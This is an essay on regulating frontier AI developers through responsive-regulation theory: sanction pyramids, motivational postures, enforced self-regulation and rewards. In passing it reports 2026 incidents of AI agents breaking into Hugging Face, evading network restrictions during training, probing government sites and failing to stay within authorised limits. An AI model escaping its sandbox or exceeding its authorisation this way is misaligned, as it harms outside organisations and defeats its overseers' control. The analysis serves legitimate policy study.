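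European law may already allow this, since the Commission can restrict a model's availability and the word "restrict" doesn't rule out a short hold or one that covers only some customers. RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's attorney general seek a similar order, though only for deployment in New York. Under the state's law on chatbots that act as companions to children, penalties can already include shutting down the chatbot, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

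A hold on release also harms customers, who have to wait for a product they want and, if the new model fixes a security flaw in the old one, keep using the flawed version. The regulator could exempt safety fixes and end the hold as soon as the developer passes the test it skipped, which would give the developer a reason to hurry. A more serious objection is that the developer can still use the model internally during the hold. A developer that wants a new model mainly to speed up its own AI research would keep most of the benefit.

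Closer supervision is milder. The regulator could send examiners to a developer that has broken a rule, require reports every month instead of every quarter, and bill the developer for the work. This would take up engineers' time but would not deter a company with billions in revenue. The main benefit is that the regulator would find the next breach sooner.

Supervision works as a rung on the ladder only if the regulator gives more of it to developers that misbehave. The Illinois audits and the examiners in RAISE Act 2.0 would apply to every developer those laws cover, so a regulator would have to add something like unannounced visits for the worst of them. It would also need enough qualified people. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access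 to company information. The European office has a similar problem. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Binding commitments would be quicker to arrange than a hold. Under the AI Act, a provider that faces an order over a systemic risk can offer measures to address the risk, and the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A developer might agree to delay a release until outside experts have tested the model. The developer would avoid a formal finding against it, and the regulator would avoid years in court. But the developer may offer something vague and the regulator may accept it to be rid of the case, which Christoph warns other providers would notice.

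The limit on computing power in RAISE Act 2.0 is the most severe of these measures, and the only one that would directly slow a developer's internal research. The state office could restrict both training and automated AI research, so a developer could not escape the limit by keeping its model private. To enforce it, officials would have to know how much computing power the developer was using and for what, and avoid cutting off safety research.

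According to StateScoop, the office could impose a limit when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The limit would depend on how dangerous the work is, so even a developer that had cooperated fully could face one. There may be good reasons to slow such a developer, but it would experience the limit as a punishment for cooperating, the payoff Scholz labels S. To use the same power as a rung on the ladder of sanctions, the office would need to state publicly whether it was responding to a risk or to misconduct, and set different terms for each.

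## Working out why a developer complies or resists

Suppose three developers skip the same safety test. One has calculated that the fine is smaller than the gain from an early release. Another thinks the test is badly designed and has told the regulator so. The third meant to run the test, but its managers lost track of who was responsible. The same penalty might deter one, antagonise another and make little difference to the third, so the regulator needs some idea of why each broke the rule.

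### Three kinds of firm

These developers match three kinds of firm that Robert Kagan and John Scholz described in 1984: amoral calculators, political citizens and organisational incompetents. A calculator breaks a rule when doing so is profitable, a political citizen when it disagrees with the rule on principle, and an incompetent firm because it is badly run. Kagan and Scholz thought that a regulator should deter calculators, negotiate with political citizens and advise incompetent firms as a consultant would.

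If a regulator can tell which kind of firm it faces, starting every firm at the base of the pyramid wastes effort. Baldwin and Black argue that where research shows that advice doesn't work on certain firms, the regulator should intervene early at a higher rung. They add that many firms respond less to the regulator than to their competitors and the habits of their industry, which could easily apply to a developer racing to release a model. They limit their case for early intervention to situations where analysing firms takes few resources, as it should with half a dozen AI developers, but the analysis is useful only if its categories fit those developers.

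John Braithwaite later accepted part of this argument. He still starts with negotiation, but the next step depends on how the regulator judges the firm. A virtuous firm gets more negotiation, a calculating one faces deterrence, and an incompetent or irrational one loses its licence. This gives up an advantage of tit for tat, which did not require the regulator to judge motives. It also contradicts Kagan and Scholz, who would send the incompetent firm an adviser.

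The main evidence against sorting firms into types comes from nursing homes. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports on research in Australia, England and the United States that began in the 1980s. The researchers tested Kagan and Scholz's types and found that Australian inspectors did not think about homes in those terms. That finding alone shows only how the inspectors thought. The stronger objection is that the same manager behaved differently at different times. A manager might work hard to exceed one standard, barely meet another, resist a third because competitors faced an easier one, and sometimes give up. The book advises inspectors to appeal to the manager's committed side, even when they can see that a particular act of compliance was grudging. An inspector who has classified the manager as a "calculator" has less reason to try this.

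### Five motivational postures

Valerie Braithwaite, who directed a tax research centre at the Australian National University, described attitudes instead of types. She called them motivational postures, meaning the stances that a person or firm takes towards an authority, including how much distance they want to keep from it. The nursing-home research produced four postures, and she added game-playing after studying tax.

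| Posture | What the firm does | Response it is said to need |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Shares the regulator's purpose and tries to exceed the standard | Persuasion, with room to do more than the rule requires |
| Capitulation | Meets the rule without caring about its purpose | Repeated inspection, because effort lapses between visits, and encouragement to aim higher |
| Resistance | Openly opposes the regulator's power or how it uses it | A fair hearing, with concessions where the firm is right |
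| Disengagement | Pays the regulator no attention | A convincing threat of closure, then removal from the industry if that fails |
| Game-playing | Studies the rules closely in order to escape them | Argument about what the rules are for, and sometimes removal |

Braithwaite and colleagues describe a game-playing nursing home whose lawyers say the standard is lower than the regulator thinks, and which may change its licence type before the rule takes effect. A developer that kept each training run just below a legal computing threshold would be doing much the same.

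In the nursing homes, resistance was easier to change than disengagement. Directors who argued with inspectors often came to comply, partly because they won some of the arguments. They were less likely to change if they saw the regulator as coercive. Fair treatment and trust improved later compliance among resisters but not among the disengaged, who also responded least to ordinary deterrence. Disengaged people did respond when they believed the regulator would go as far as closing them down. No American authority can close down an AI developer, so the response the theory recommends for the hardest cases is unavailable in the United States.

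Ordinary penalties did not have a strong effect on nursing homes in general. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) compared the interview answers of 410 chief executives with their homes' official compliance records. It found partial support for the idea that executives who expected detection complied better, and none for an effect of severe sanctions. The available sanctions covered a narrow range, so the study could not show what a far harsher penalty would have done.

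The tax researchers used questionnaires in which people rated statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then grouped the answers into postures. One statement for game-playing was "I like the game of finding the grey area of tax law". Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart (2005), in *The threat of taxation*, compared 2,292 people who had invested in tax avoidance schemes with 2,605 taxpayers who had never been in conflict with the tax office. They combined the postures into two scales, one running from cooperation to resistance and the other covering disengagement and game-playing. The scales scored 0.55 and 0.54 for reliability, which measures how consistently the parts of a scale vary together. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, so these groupings are loose. Because the tax office sent the invitations to investors, the most disengaged were probably the least likely to be among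 the 43 per cent who accepted.

*Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance* (Braithwaite and Reinhart, 2013) found that taxpayers under investigation felt more threatened than others but coped in different ways. Some thought of tax as a moral duty, some felt oppressed, and some tried to take control of what they paid. Deterrence produced resistance when feelings of oppression outweighed the sense of moral duty, and a more dismissive defiance when the wish for control also outweighed that sense of duty. Yet people who perceived stronger deterrence later evaded less tax. A threat can therefore improve compliance overall while making some of the people it targets more defiant.

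Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that small businesses in New Zealand could also hold more than one posture at once. Fair treatment could reduce resistance there too, but disengagement and game-playing were harder to manage, so Tan and Braithwaite advised authorities to act before those attitudes set in.

All of these respondents were individuals or ran small organisations. An AI developer employs thousands of people, and its lawyers, lobbyists and safety researchers may hold different postures. A regulator has to infer the company's posture from its conduct, because the company's lawyers would know which answers to give on a questionnaire.

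### Reading the conduct of AI developers

One piece of evidence is whether a developer signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, published in July 2025. The European Commission's list of signatories that summer included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

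Meta looks like a resister. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But refusing the Code also left Meta free to choose its own way of proving compliance, which would suit a game-player. Its later conduct is mixed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down, but also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security.

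xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions overreached. This could be an honest distinction, and it would fit the finding that one firm can hold several postures. A company minimising its legal exposure would make the same choice, though, because copyright holders were already suing AI developers over their training data.

Signing the Code doesn't clearly reveal a company's motives either. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets fines, so a calculating company has a reason to sign. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. This might be capitulation, but a company can share a rule's purpose and still dislike the rule. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, could be disengaged or could see too little at stake in Europe. The regulator can probably learn most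 from Meta's open refusal, because it came with specific objections that officials could answer.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives a regulator more evidence. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September.

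On 20 September an agent in a training run evaded network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. By the end of the month it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

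A generous reading is that OpenAI paused out of commitment, since it stopped valuable work that no American official had the legal power to stop. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. If a new model would raise revenue of $70 billion a year by 5 per cent, as in the earlier example, a two-week delay costs about $135 million. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and 0.01 per cent of that is $140 million. If the pause prevented even that small a fall in the valuation, it was worth the money. An expensive pause is therefore weak evidence of commitment in a company of this size.

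OpenAI's pauses may also have been capitulation. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the September pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, which would give the company a reason to placate officials. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI knew about the inquiry, even the August pause could have been an attempt to impress the Commission.

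OpenAI also fits Kagan and Scholz's description of an incompetent firm, because it failed to contain its agents in July and again in September. It may have been fully committed to containing them but not known how. Kagan and Scholz would have the regulator send experts to help, while John Braithwaite's later scheme would point towards taking away the company's licence, if it had one. A regulator that judged OpenAI incompetent would still have to choose between these responses, based mostly on how much damage the next failure could do.

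Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the weakest evidence of commitment, since businesses would hesitate to buy a model that exceeds its authority. The end of a pause is better evidence than its start. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. If it had named those safeguards in advance, an outsider could check whether they were in place when work resumed.

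Public statements are weak evidence of a developer's motives because they are easy to make. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which might show commitment or a wish to replace stricter state laws (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, although earlier in the year Anthropic had weakened its own pledge to pause. A company near the front also has something to gain if everyone slows down. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies is better evidence, because Anthropic committed to it unilaterally and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). A regulator can check whether the evaluators arrived and what they were able to see.

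### The cost of a wrong reading

In 1998 the Australian tax office misread the motives of about 42,000 people who had invested in mass-marketed tax avoidance schemes. Braithwaite and colleagues describe how it demanded unpaid tax from them, with penalties and interest. Many said that accountants and financial planners had sold them the schemes as legitimate, and they resented the implication that they were cheats. Most refused to pay, even after the office cut the interest rate in 2001. In 2002 it acknowledged that many investors had received bad advice, dropped penalties and interest, and let them deduct the cash they had actually spent. In the end 87 per cent settled.

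The acknowledgement probably helped, but the offer also roughly halved most people's debts, and two courts ruled for the tax office while the offer was open. Any of these could have persuaded people to accept. The office had also made the opposite mistake, giving the schemes' sellers years to exploit its trust. Deductions from the schemes rose from A$54 million in 1993–94 to more than A$1 billion in 1997–98 before the crackdown. The final offer excluded accountants, financial planners and tax lawyers, a distinction the office might have drawn at the start.

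Inspectors can also go wrong in how they express disapproval. According to *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), compliance improved in Australian nursing homes where inspectors condemned breaches but treated managers with respect. It fell by about as much where inspectors stigmatised managers, and homes with tolerant inspectors came in between. The respectful approach had no effect where the home and the inspection team had no ongoing relationship, which is a reason to assign the same officials to each AI developer over time.

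When there are very few firms, officials who judge motives fairly accurately will still make many wrong accusations. Suppose that one of six developers is a game-player and that officials judge each developer correctly four times in five. On average, they will identify 0.8 game-players and wrongly accuse one of the other five developers, so most of their accusations will be wrong.

If officials are too trusting, a game-playing developer gets to release its model early. If they are too suspicious, an honest developer may stop volunteering its failures, and officials will know less about the whole industry. They can reduce both risks by requiring the same tests and records from every developer, whatever its posture. Their judgment of a developer's posture would then affect only how they speak to it and which sanction they try next.

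### Evidence that is hard to stage

A developer's politeness in meetings is weak evidence of its attitude to regulation, because it can train its executives not to argue. Braithwaite and colleagues report that large American nursing-home chains taped the meetings at which inspectors presented their findings, so that head office could correct any manager who argued. The chains preferred grudging compliance or game-playing to open resistance.

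Paperwork can mislead too. In one American nursing home, the researchers found blank medication sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had already signed. The same home had to set goals for its residents and chose trivial ones, such as getting a resident to smoke in her room only three days a week. A developer could likewise set itself a safety threshold that no model was likely to reach. Officials should compare the paperwork with evidence the developer did not produce for them. They could pick a past week at random, ask for the computing logs, and check whether the reported safety tests ran when the developer said they did. They could also rerun a test on a stored copy of the model.

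Random audit dates would help officials identify capitulation, because a capitulating firm works hardest when it expects an audit. If a developer's testing increased before every audit and fell afterwards, officials would have reason to doubt its commitment.

The regulator could also compare a developer's judgements with those of outsiders. In the Australian research, homes' ratings of their own compliance correlated at 0.88 with the state's ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Officials could ask independent experts to rate the severity of a sample of incidents that the developer had already rated. Ratings that were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the experts' might mean the developer had a poor method, while ratings that were nearly always lower would look more like game-playing.

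A developer's response to a breach is also evidence. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) describes a tax office model in which officers consider whether offenders criticise their own conduct and are prepared to make amends. An apology is easy to write, but officials can test whether a repair works and read internal messages to see how long staff suspected a problem before the company reported it. For the Hugging Face break-in, they would want to know what OpenAI's staff knew before 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

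Several people should make the assessment separately. Braithwaite and colleagues cite research in which colleagues' ratings of doctors were reliable only with at least 11 raters. In the example of six developers, if officials accuse a developer only when two independent assessments both identify it as a game-player, they accuse an average of 0.2 innocent developers instead of 1, but miss the game-player 36 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. This gain depends on the assessors making different mistakes, so one could work from computing logs and the other from confidential interviews with engineers.

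## Starting with persuasion and self-written rules

Officials seldom know at first why a developer behaves as it does, and responsive regulation has them begin by assuming good faith. At the base of the pyramid, they explain what the law is for, publish guidance, answer questions, raise weaknesses in private and agree on a plan with dates for fixing them. A developer that rejects the advice faces no penalty at this stage, but officials will remember the refusal.

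The European Union's AI Office worked this way for a year. Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, according to the Commission, the office received information from the providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce severe risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, remembers the office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". He saw the dialogue first hand, but from the companies' side.

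### When technology outruns the rules

Braithwaite's sixth postulate holds that regulators must rely mainly on persuasion where technology changes faster than the rules. After the technology changes, a detailed rule may require an obsolete safeguard and omit a new danger, so punishing breaches of it does little for safety. An inspector can still appeal to the rule's purpose. Braithwaite thought that a regulator that habitually cooperated could win respect for the spirit of a law even where the text was full of gaps.

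Events in the summer of 2026 support the premise. AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations. The AI Act contains exemptions for research, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A regulator that could only penalise clear breaches would have had an uncertain case, but one that could also talk to the companies could at least have asked what had gone wrong and what they were changing.

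It is hard to be confident that persuasion will work, because the regulator has to know something useful to the company. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that inspectors who move from firm to firm can carry good ideas from the innovators to the laggards. An AI regulator could do this too, if it had enough people who understood the work and could protect each company's secrets. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there worked on AI safety before the office's enforcement powers began. They had to deal with companies that employ thousands.

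Dialogue with developers can't reveal incidents that the developers haven't noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office had been talking to developers for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those talks didn't prevent the break-in, though they may have prevented other incidents that nobody heard about.

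Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a recommendation close to Braithwaite's but trust developers less. They advise governments to begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and to add specific rules as knowledge improves. They favour general rules at first because the technology changes fast, and because they assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging a practice than at prescribing one in detail. But they also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so they want close oversight from the start and urgent hiring by regulators.

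### Enforced self-regulation, step by step

If the developer understands the technology best, the state can make it write the rules and then hold it to them. This is enforced self-regulation, the layer above plain self-regulation in Braithwaite's pyramid for whole industries. Ayres and Braithwaite describe it as follows:

1. The state requires each company to write rules for a given hazard, fitted to its own operations.
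2. Public-interest groups comment on the draft. The agency approves it or sends it back for strengthening, and may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards in legislation.
3. The company sets up its own inspection group, independent of the managers whose work it checks. Government inspectors mostly check that the group is independent and tough enough.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency. A director who fails to report commits a crime.
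5. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, although the company wrote them.

Suppose a developer's rules bar agents from having internet access during a cyber-attack test until two engineers have checked the network restrictions. The agency reads the rule, asks for a third check by someone outside the testing team, and approves it. Before a launch, a manager skips the checks to save a day and overrules the inspection group's objection. The group's director reports this to the agency, which can prosecute the company for breaking its own rule without arguing over what "reasonable precautions" means.

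Ayres and Braithwaite expected self-written rules to be simpler than general ones, because they need to fit only one company. They also expected these rules to change faster. When an agency lets one company replace an old test with a better one, it sets no precedent that others can exploit. This would suit AI, where a test that is sensible one year may be useless the next.

Insiders can also inspect more thoroughly than officials. At an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that three inspectors from headquarters made unannounced visits twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day and gave notice. A quality manager elsewhere suspected that his laboratory staff were dismissing bad results as errors, so he slipped weak samples into their work to see if the staff would report them. An AI developer's inspection group could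 similarly give its testers a model it had secretly trained to hide a dangerous skill.

Parts of the scheme already existed in 1992. American coal mines wrote their own roof-support plans, which the federal mine safety agency approved. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a company official received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow the approved plan. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules. They also found no industry that combined state approval of a company's rules with state supervision of its internal inspectors, so the full model was untested.

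They worried about the cost of approving so many sets of rules. For mine plans, routine approvals took a couple of person-days and innovative plans up to 30. If six AI developers each revised their rules four times a year and each revision took 30 person-days to approve, the total would be 720 person-days, or about three officials' work. A safety framework for a frontier model is much harder to judge than a mine's roof plan. If approval took ten times as long, the regulator would need about 33 officials, which is most of the AI Office's safety staff but a small expense for a government.

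Company lawyers will study the draft rules more closely than any official and may slip in provisions whose effect the agency misses. Ayres and Braithwaite had a weaker answer to this problem, replying only that general rules have loopholes too.

The inspection group's independence may also be harder to protect in AI than in the drug industry. In some drug companies, only the chief executive could overrule the quality control director's decision on a batch, and had to do so in writing. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this would rarely happen, since a chief executive would be foolish to risk injuring customers for one batch. But a frontier model is worth far more than that to its developer. When a month's delay could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a chief executive has a strong reason to overrule the safety staff, and the duty to tell the state becomes the main protection.

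### Frameworks that nobody has to approve

The laws in California, New York and Illinois adopt part of this model by binding large developers to the safety frameworks they publish. They do not require the state to approve the frameworks' content, so officials can penalise a company for breaking its framework but cannot reject a weak one.

An older American scheme for preventing oil spills also did not require the regulator's advance approval. Companies that handled oil had to write their own prevention plans, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if oil spilled. Departing from the plan could cost a company $5,000 a day. But the companies had to follow the agency's guidelines, and a professional engineer had to certify that each plan met good engineering practice. AI safety has no settled practice to certify against, so the lack of advance approval is more serious for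 AI.

European law goes further, because the AI Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission can therefore object to a framework that doesn't reduce risk enough, even if the company has followed it perfectly. However, three AI governance groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue in an open letter to European leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

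Without approval, a law of this kind can penalise developers for making stronger promises. One developer might promise to stop training if a model passes a danger threshold, while another promises only to consider appropriate measures. If both developers' models pass the threshold and both keep training, the state can fine only the first, because the second has kept its word. This gives developers a reason to promise less.

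Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can weaken a voluntary promise. This safety framework had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The rewritten policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, which Anthropic describes in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026).

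A reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer pauses and its rivals don't, the most careful company falls behind and the public may be no safer. But the new condition isn't met when the race is close, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 show that a company can stop without having promised to, but a firm pledge lets outsiders tell when the company ought to stop.

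A law requiring a company to follow its published framework would not protect such a pledge, because the company could remove it and then do what the pledge had forbidden. Under enforced self-regulation, the company would have to ask the agency before removing the pledge. The agency could see every developer's progress, so it would be a better judge of who was ahead. It might still face an awkward choice, because holding Anthropic to a pledge no rival had made would teach other developers never to make one. Approving each company's rules separately doesn't solve this, so the state would need a minimum that applies to all of them.

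### A federal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed such a minimum in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained a model, or begun to train one, with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would write and publish a safety framework covering five dangers:

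- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyber-attacks
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control over AI systems

For each danger, the framework would have to explain how the developer tests for it, which results require action, and when the developer will notify the federal government.

After the first round of frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards and revise them periodically. Developers could advise on the standards but not write them. Government examiners would then check separately whether each developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). Accredited private firms might eventually help with compliance checks, but only the government could decide adequacy, a judgement the state laws omit.

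Revisions could raise the minimum or loosen its technical requirements as safety methods improved, but they could not reduce the public's margin of safety. If this had been law in February 2026, and the minimum had included a duty to pause when safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic could not have dropped its pledge on its own. It would also have had less reason to, because its rivals would have had the same duty.

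If the regulator and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. This gives the developer a strong reason to settle early, but it also makes the regulator's mistakes expensive. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost about $290 million, so a mistaken objection that took a month to resolve would cost as much as a large European fine. If an unforeseen danger fell outside the standards, senior officials could order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

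The rising minimum may also discourage companies from sharing expensive safety ideas, because a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard may prompt the regulator to require it of everyone, including that developer. But a company that already has the safeguard may welcome a requirement that makes its rivals pay for it too.

The adequacy check assumes that officials can recognise an adequate framework. Schuett and colleagues think this is easier than writing detailed rules, but ARI's regulator would have to do some of both. ARI would place its examiners in a standing team like the one the US Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. That would help officials learn how each developer works, but the closeness might also make them sympathetic to it, a risk known as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite would require a company's safety staff to report to the state when managers overrule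 them. ARI would only protect employees who choose to report, which is weaker because they could keep quiet.

### Information requests and a voluntary accord

In late August 2026 the European Commission used its new powers to request information from AI companies. Legal commentary on Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's date of 24 August must be closer, because Borak (2026) reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

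The choice of companies fits the theory well. The office talked first, then sent formal letters to the companies that would not talk. Virkkunen also said that some leading developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. This shows other companies that dialogue may spare them a formal inquiry. However, signing up to cooperate did not protect a company whose agents had caused trouble. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, along with several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

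Mondaq and dpa call the letters legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, companies need not answer a "simple" request, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. In Mondaq's reading, a provider of general-purpose models can also be fined for ignoring a request, up to the Act's usual ceiling. The ceiling's fixed sum of €15 million is 30 per cent of a €50 million turnover, so the potential fine is proportionally largest for the lesser-known firms that had ignored the office.

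A request for information can get a developer to commit to an account of events, and a false answer is then an offence even if lawyers still disagree about the conduct it describes. But the request cannot show that the answer is true. The Commission has been building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

A month later, the White House took a different approach with its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit explained in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026) that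 no court can enforce it.

The accord could still do some good. It took effect without waiting for Congress, and a board committee gives safety staff someone senior to complain to. If a company publicly promised an outside audit and never held one, the Federal Trade Commission might also be able to act against it for deceiving customers, but only if the promise was specific enough. Like enforced self-regulation, the accord relies on the company's own controls, but it doesn't require the government to approve them or the company to report when managers overrule the auditor, and it carries no penalty.

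The signatories may have had an unwritten penalty in mind. ARI claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it did not specify. If that is true, companies had a reason to please the White House. But a threat with unknown criteria is a poor substitute for a rung on the enforcement pyramid, because developers can't tell what conduct would trigger the penalty or get it lifted.

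The accord also covers only companies that were willing to sign, whereas the European letters went to companies that had avoided even a conversation. After the first replies, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November, according to ECO. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk describes.

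In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The sources thought the Commission might get around the research exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If it opens proceedings on that timetable, it will have moved from informal dialogue to a formal case within about six months of gaining its powers.

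## Rewarding developers that lead on safety

Formal proceedings could make OpenAI or Anthropic comply with the AI Act, but would give neither a reason to do more than it requires. AI safety has no settled practice, so the best safeguards will often come from a company doing more than the law demands. Braithwaite and his colleagues came to see the same gap in their theory, and added a pyramid of supports that ranks rewards and help. A regulator that has only sanctions looks for problems and fixes them, and Braithwaite writes that it also needs to find strengths and expand them.

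### How the supports are meant to work

The supports are meant to raise standards across an industry. When a leading firm adopts a practice that goes beyond the rules, the regulator encourages it. Once the leader has shown that the practice works, the regulator gets the other firms to adopt it, by persuasion or by making it compulsory.

Braithwaite has published a pyramid of supports for pharmaceuticals. Such pyramids usually begin with education about something the firm already does well, then move up to informal praise, prizes or grants that help the firm extend the practice, and finally a rare public honour. If a drug company started inspecting its suppliers' factories without notice, an inspector might discuss the results with the company, then write to its chief executive to praise the scheme. The agency might later pay the company to train others, and give it a national award if the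 scheme found faults that ordinary inspections had missed. By then the agency would have the evidence to require all drug companies to inspect their suppliers without notice.

A firm can be on both pyramids at once. For example, a regulator can praise its supplier checks and fine it for its advertising, without having to decide whether it is a good firm overall.

### The case against rewards

Much of the case against rewards comes from Braithwaite himself, who argued in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that punishment is generally more useful to a regulator than reward. In most markets, firms must compete because rivals can take their customers. A regulator usually has no rival, so a firm that wants more of its rewards may do better to lobby over the criteria or embellish its figures. Braithwaite calls this a "fixer or game-playing mentality". He also expected firms to resent a regulator that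 steers them with rewards more than they resent market discipline.

Rewards are especially harmful in the middle of the enforcement pyramid, where they create moral hazard, a reason to behave worse because someone else will bear the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and the regulator pays half for any developer that has ignored a warning. A developer that installs the safeguard when first asked pays $10 million, while one that waits until it has ignored a warning pays $5 million, so developers would learn to wait.

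Paying firms to obey the law can also lead them to see obedience as something they should be paid for. In a Swiss survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, published in 1997, about half the respondents were willing to accept a nuclear waste site in their community. When the researchers added an offer of compensation, only about a quarter were. Some people had apparently seen accepting the site as a civic duty and stopped seeing it that way once money was involved. The survey covered individuals, so it is weak evidence about how a company's board would respond, but the result could apply to the engineers and safety staff whose sense of duty a regulator relies on.

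Braithwaite accepted that rewards can work at the base of the pyramid, but only if the regulator can measure the conduct openly and easily and the firm is weak compared with the regulator. The firm must also lack the "weapons of the weak", such as foot-dragging and feigned ignorance, that weaker parties use to quietly defeat a scheme.

Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. The developers also have more money and technical staff than their regulators. A cash prize would hardly interest them, since a company with annualized revenue of $70 billion takes in $10 million in about 75 minutes.

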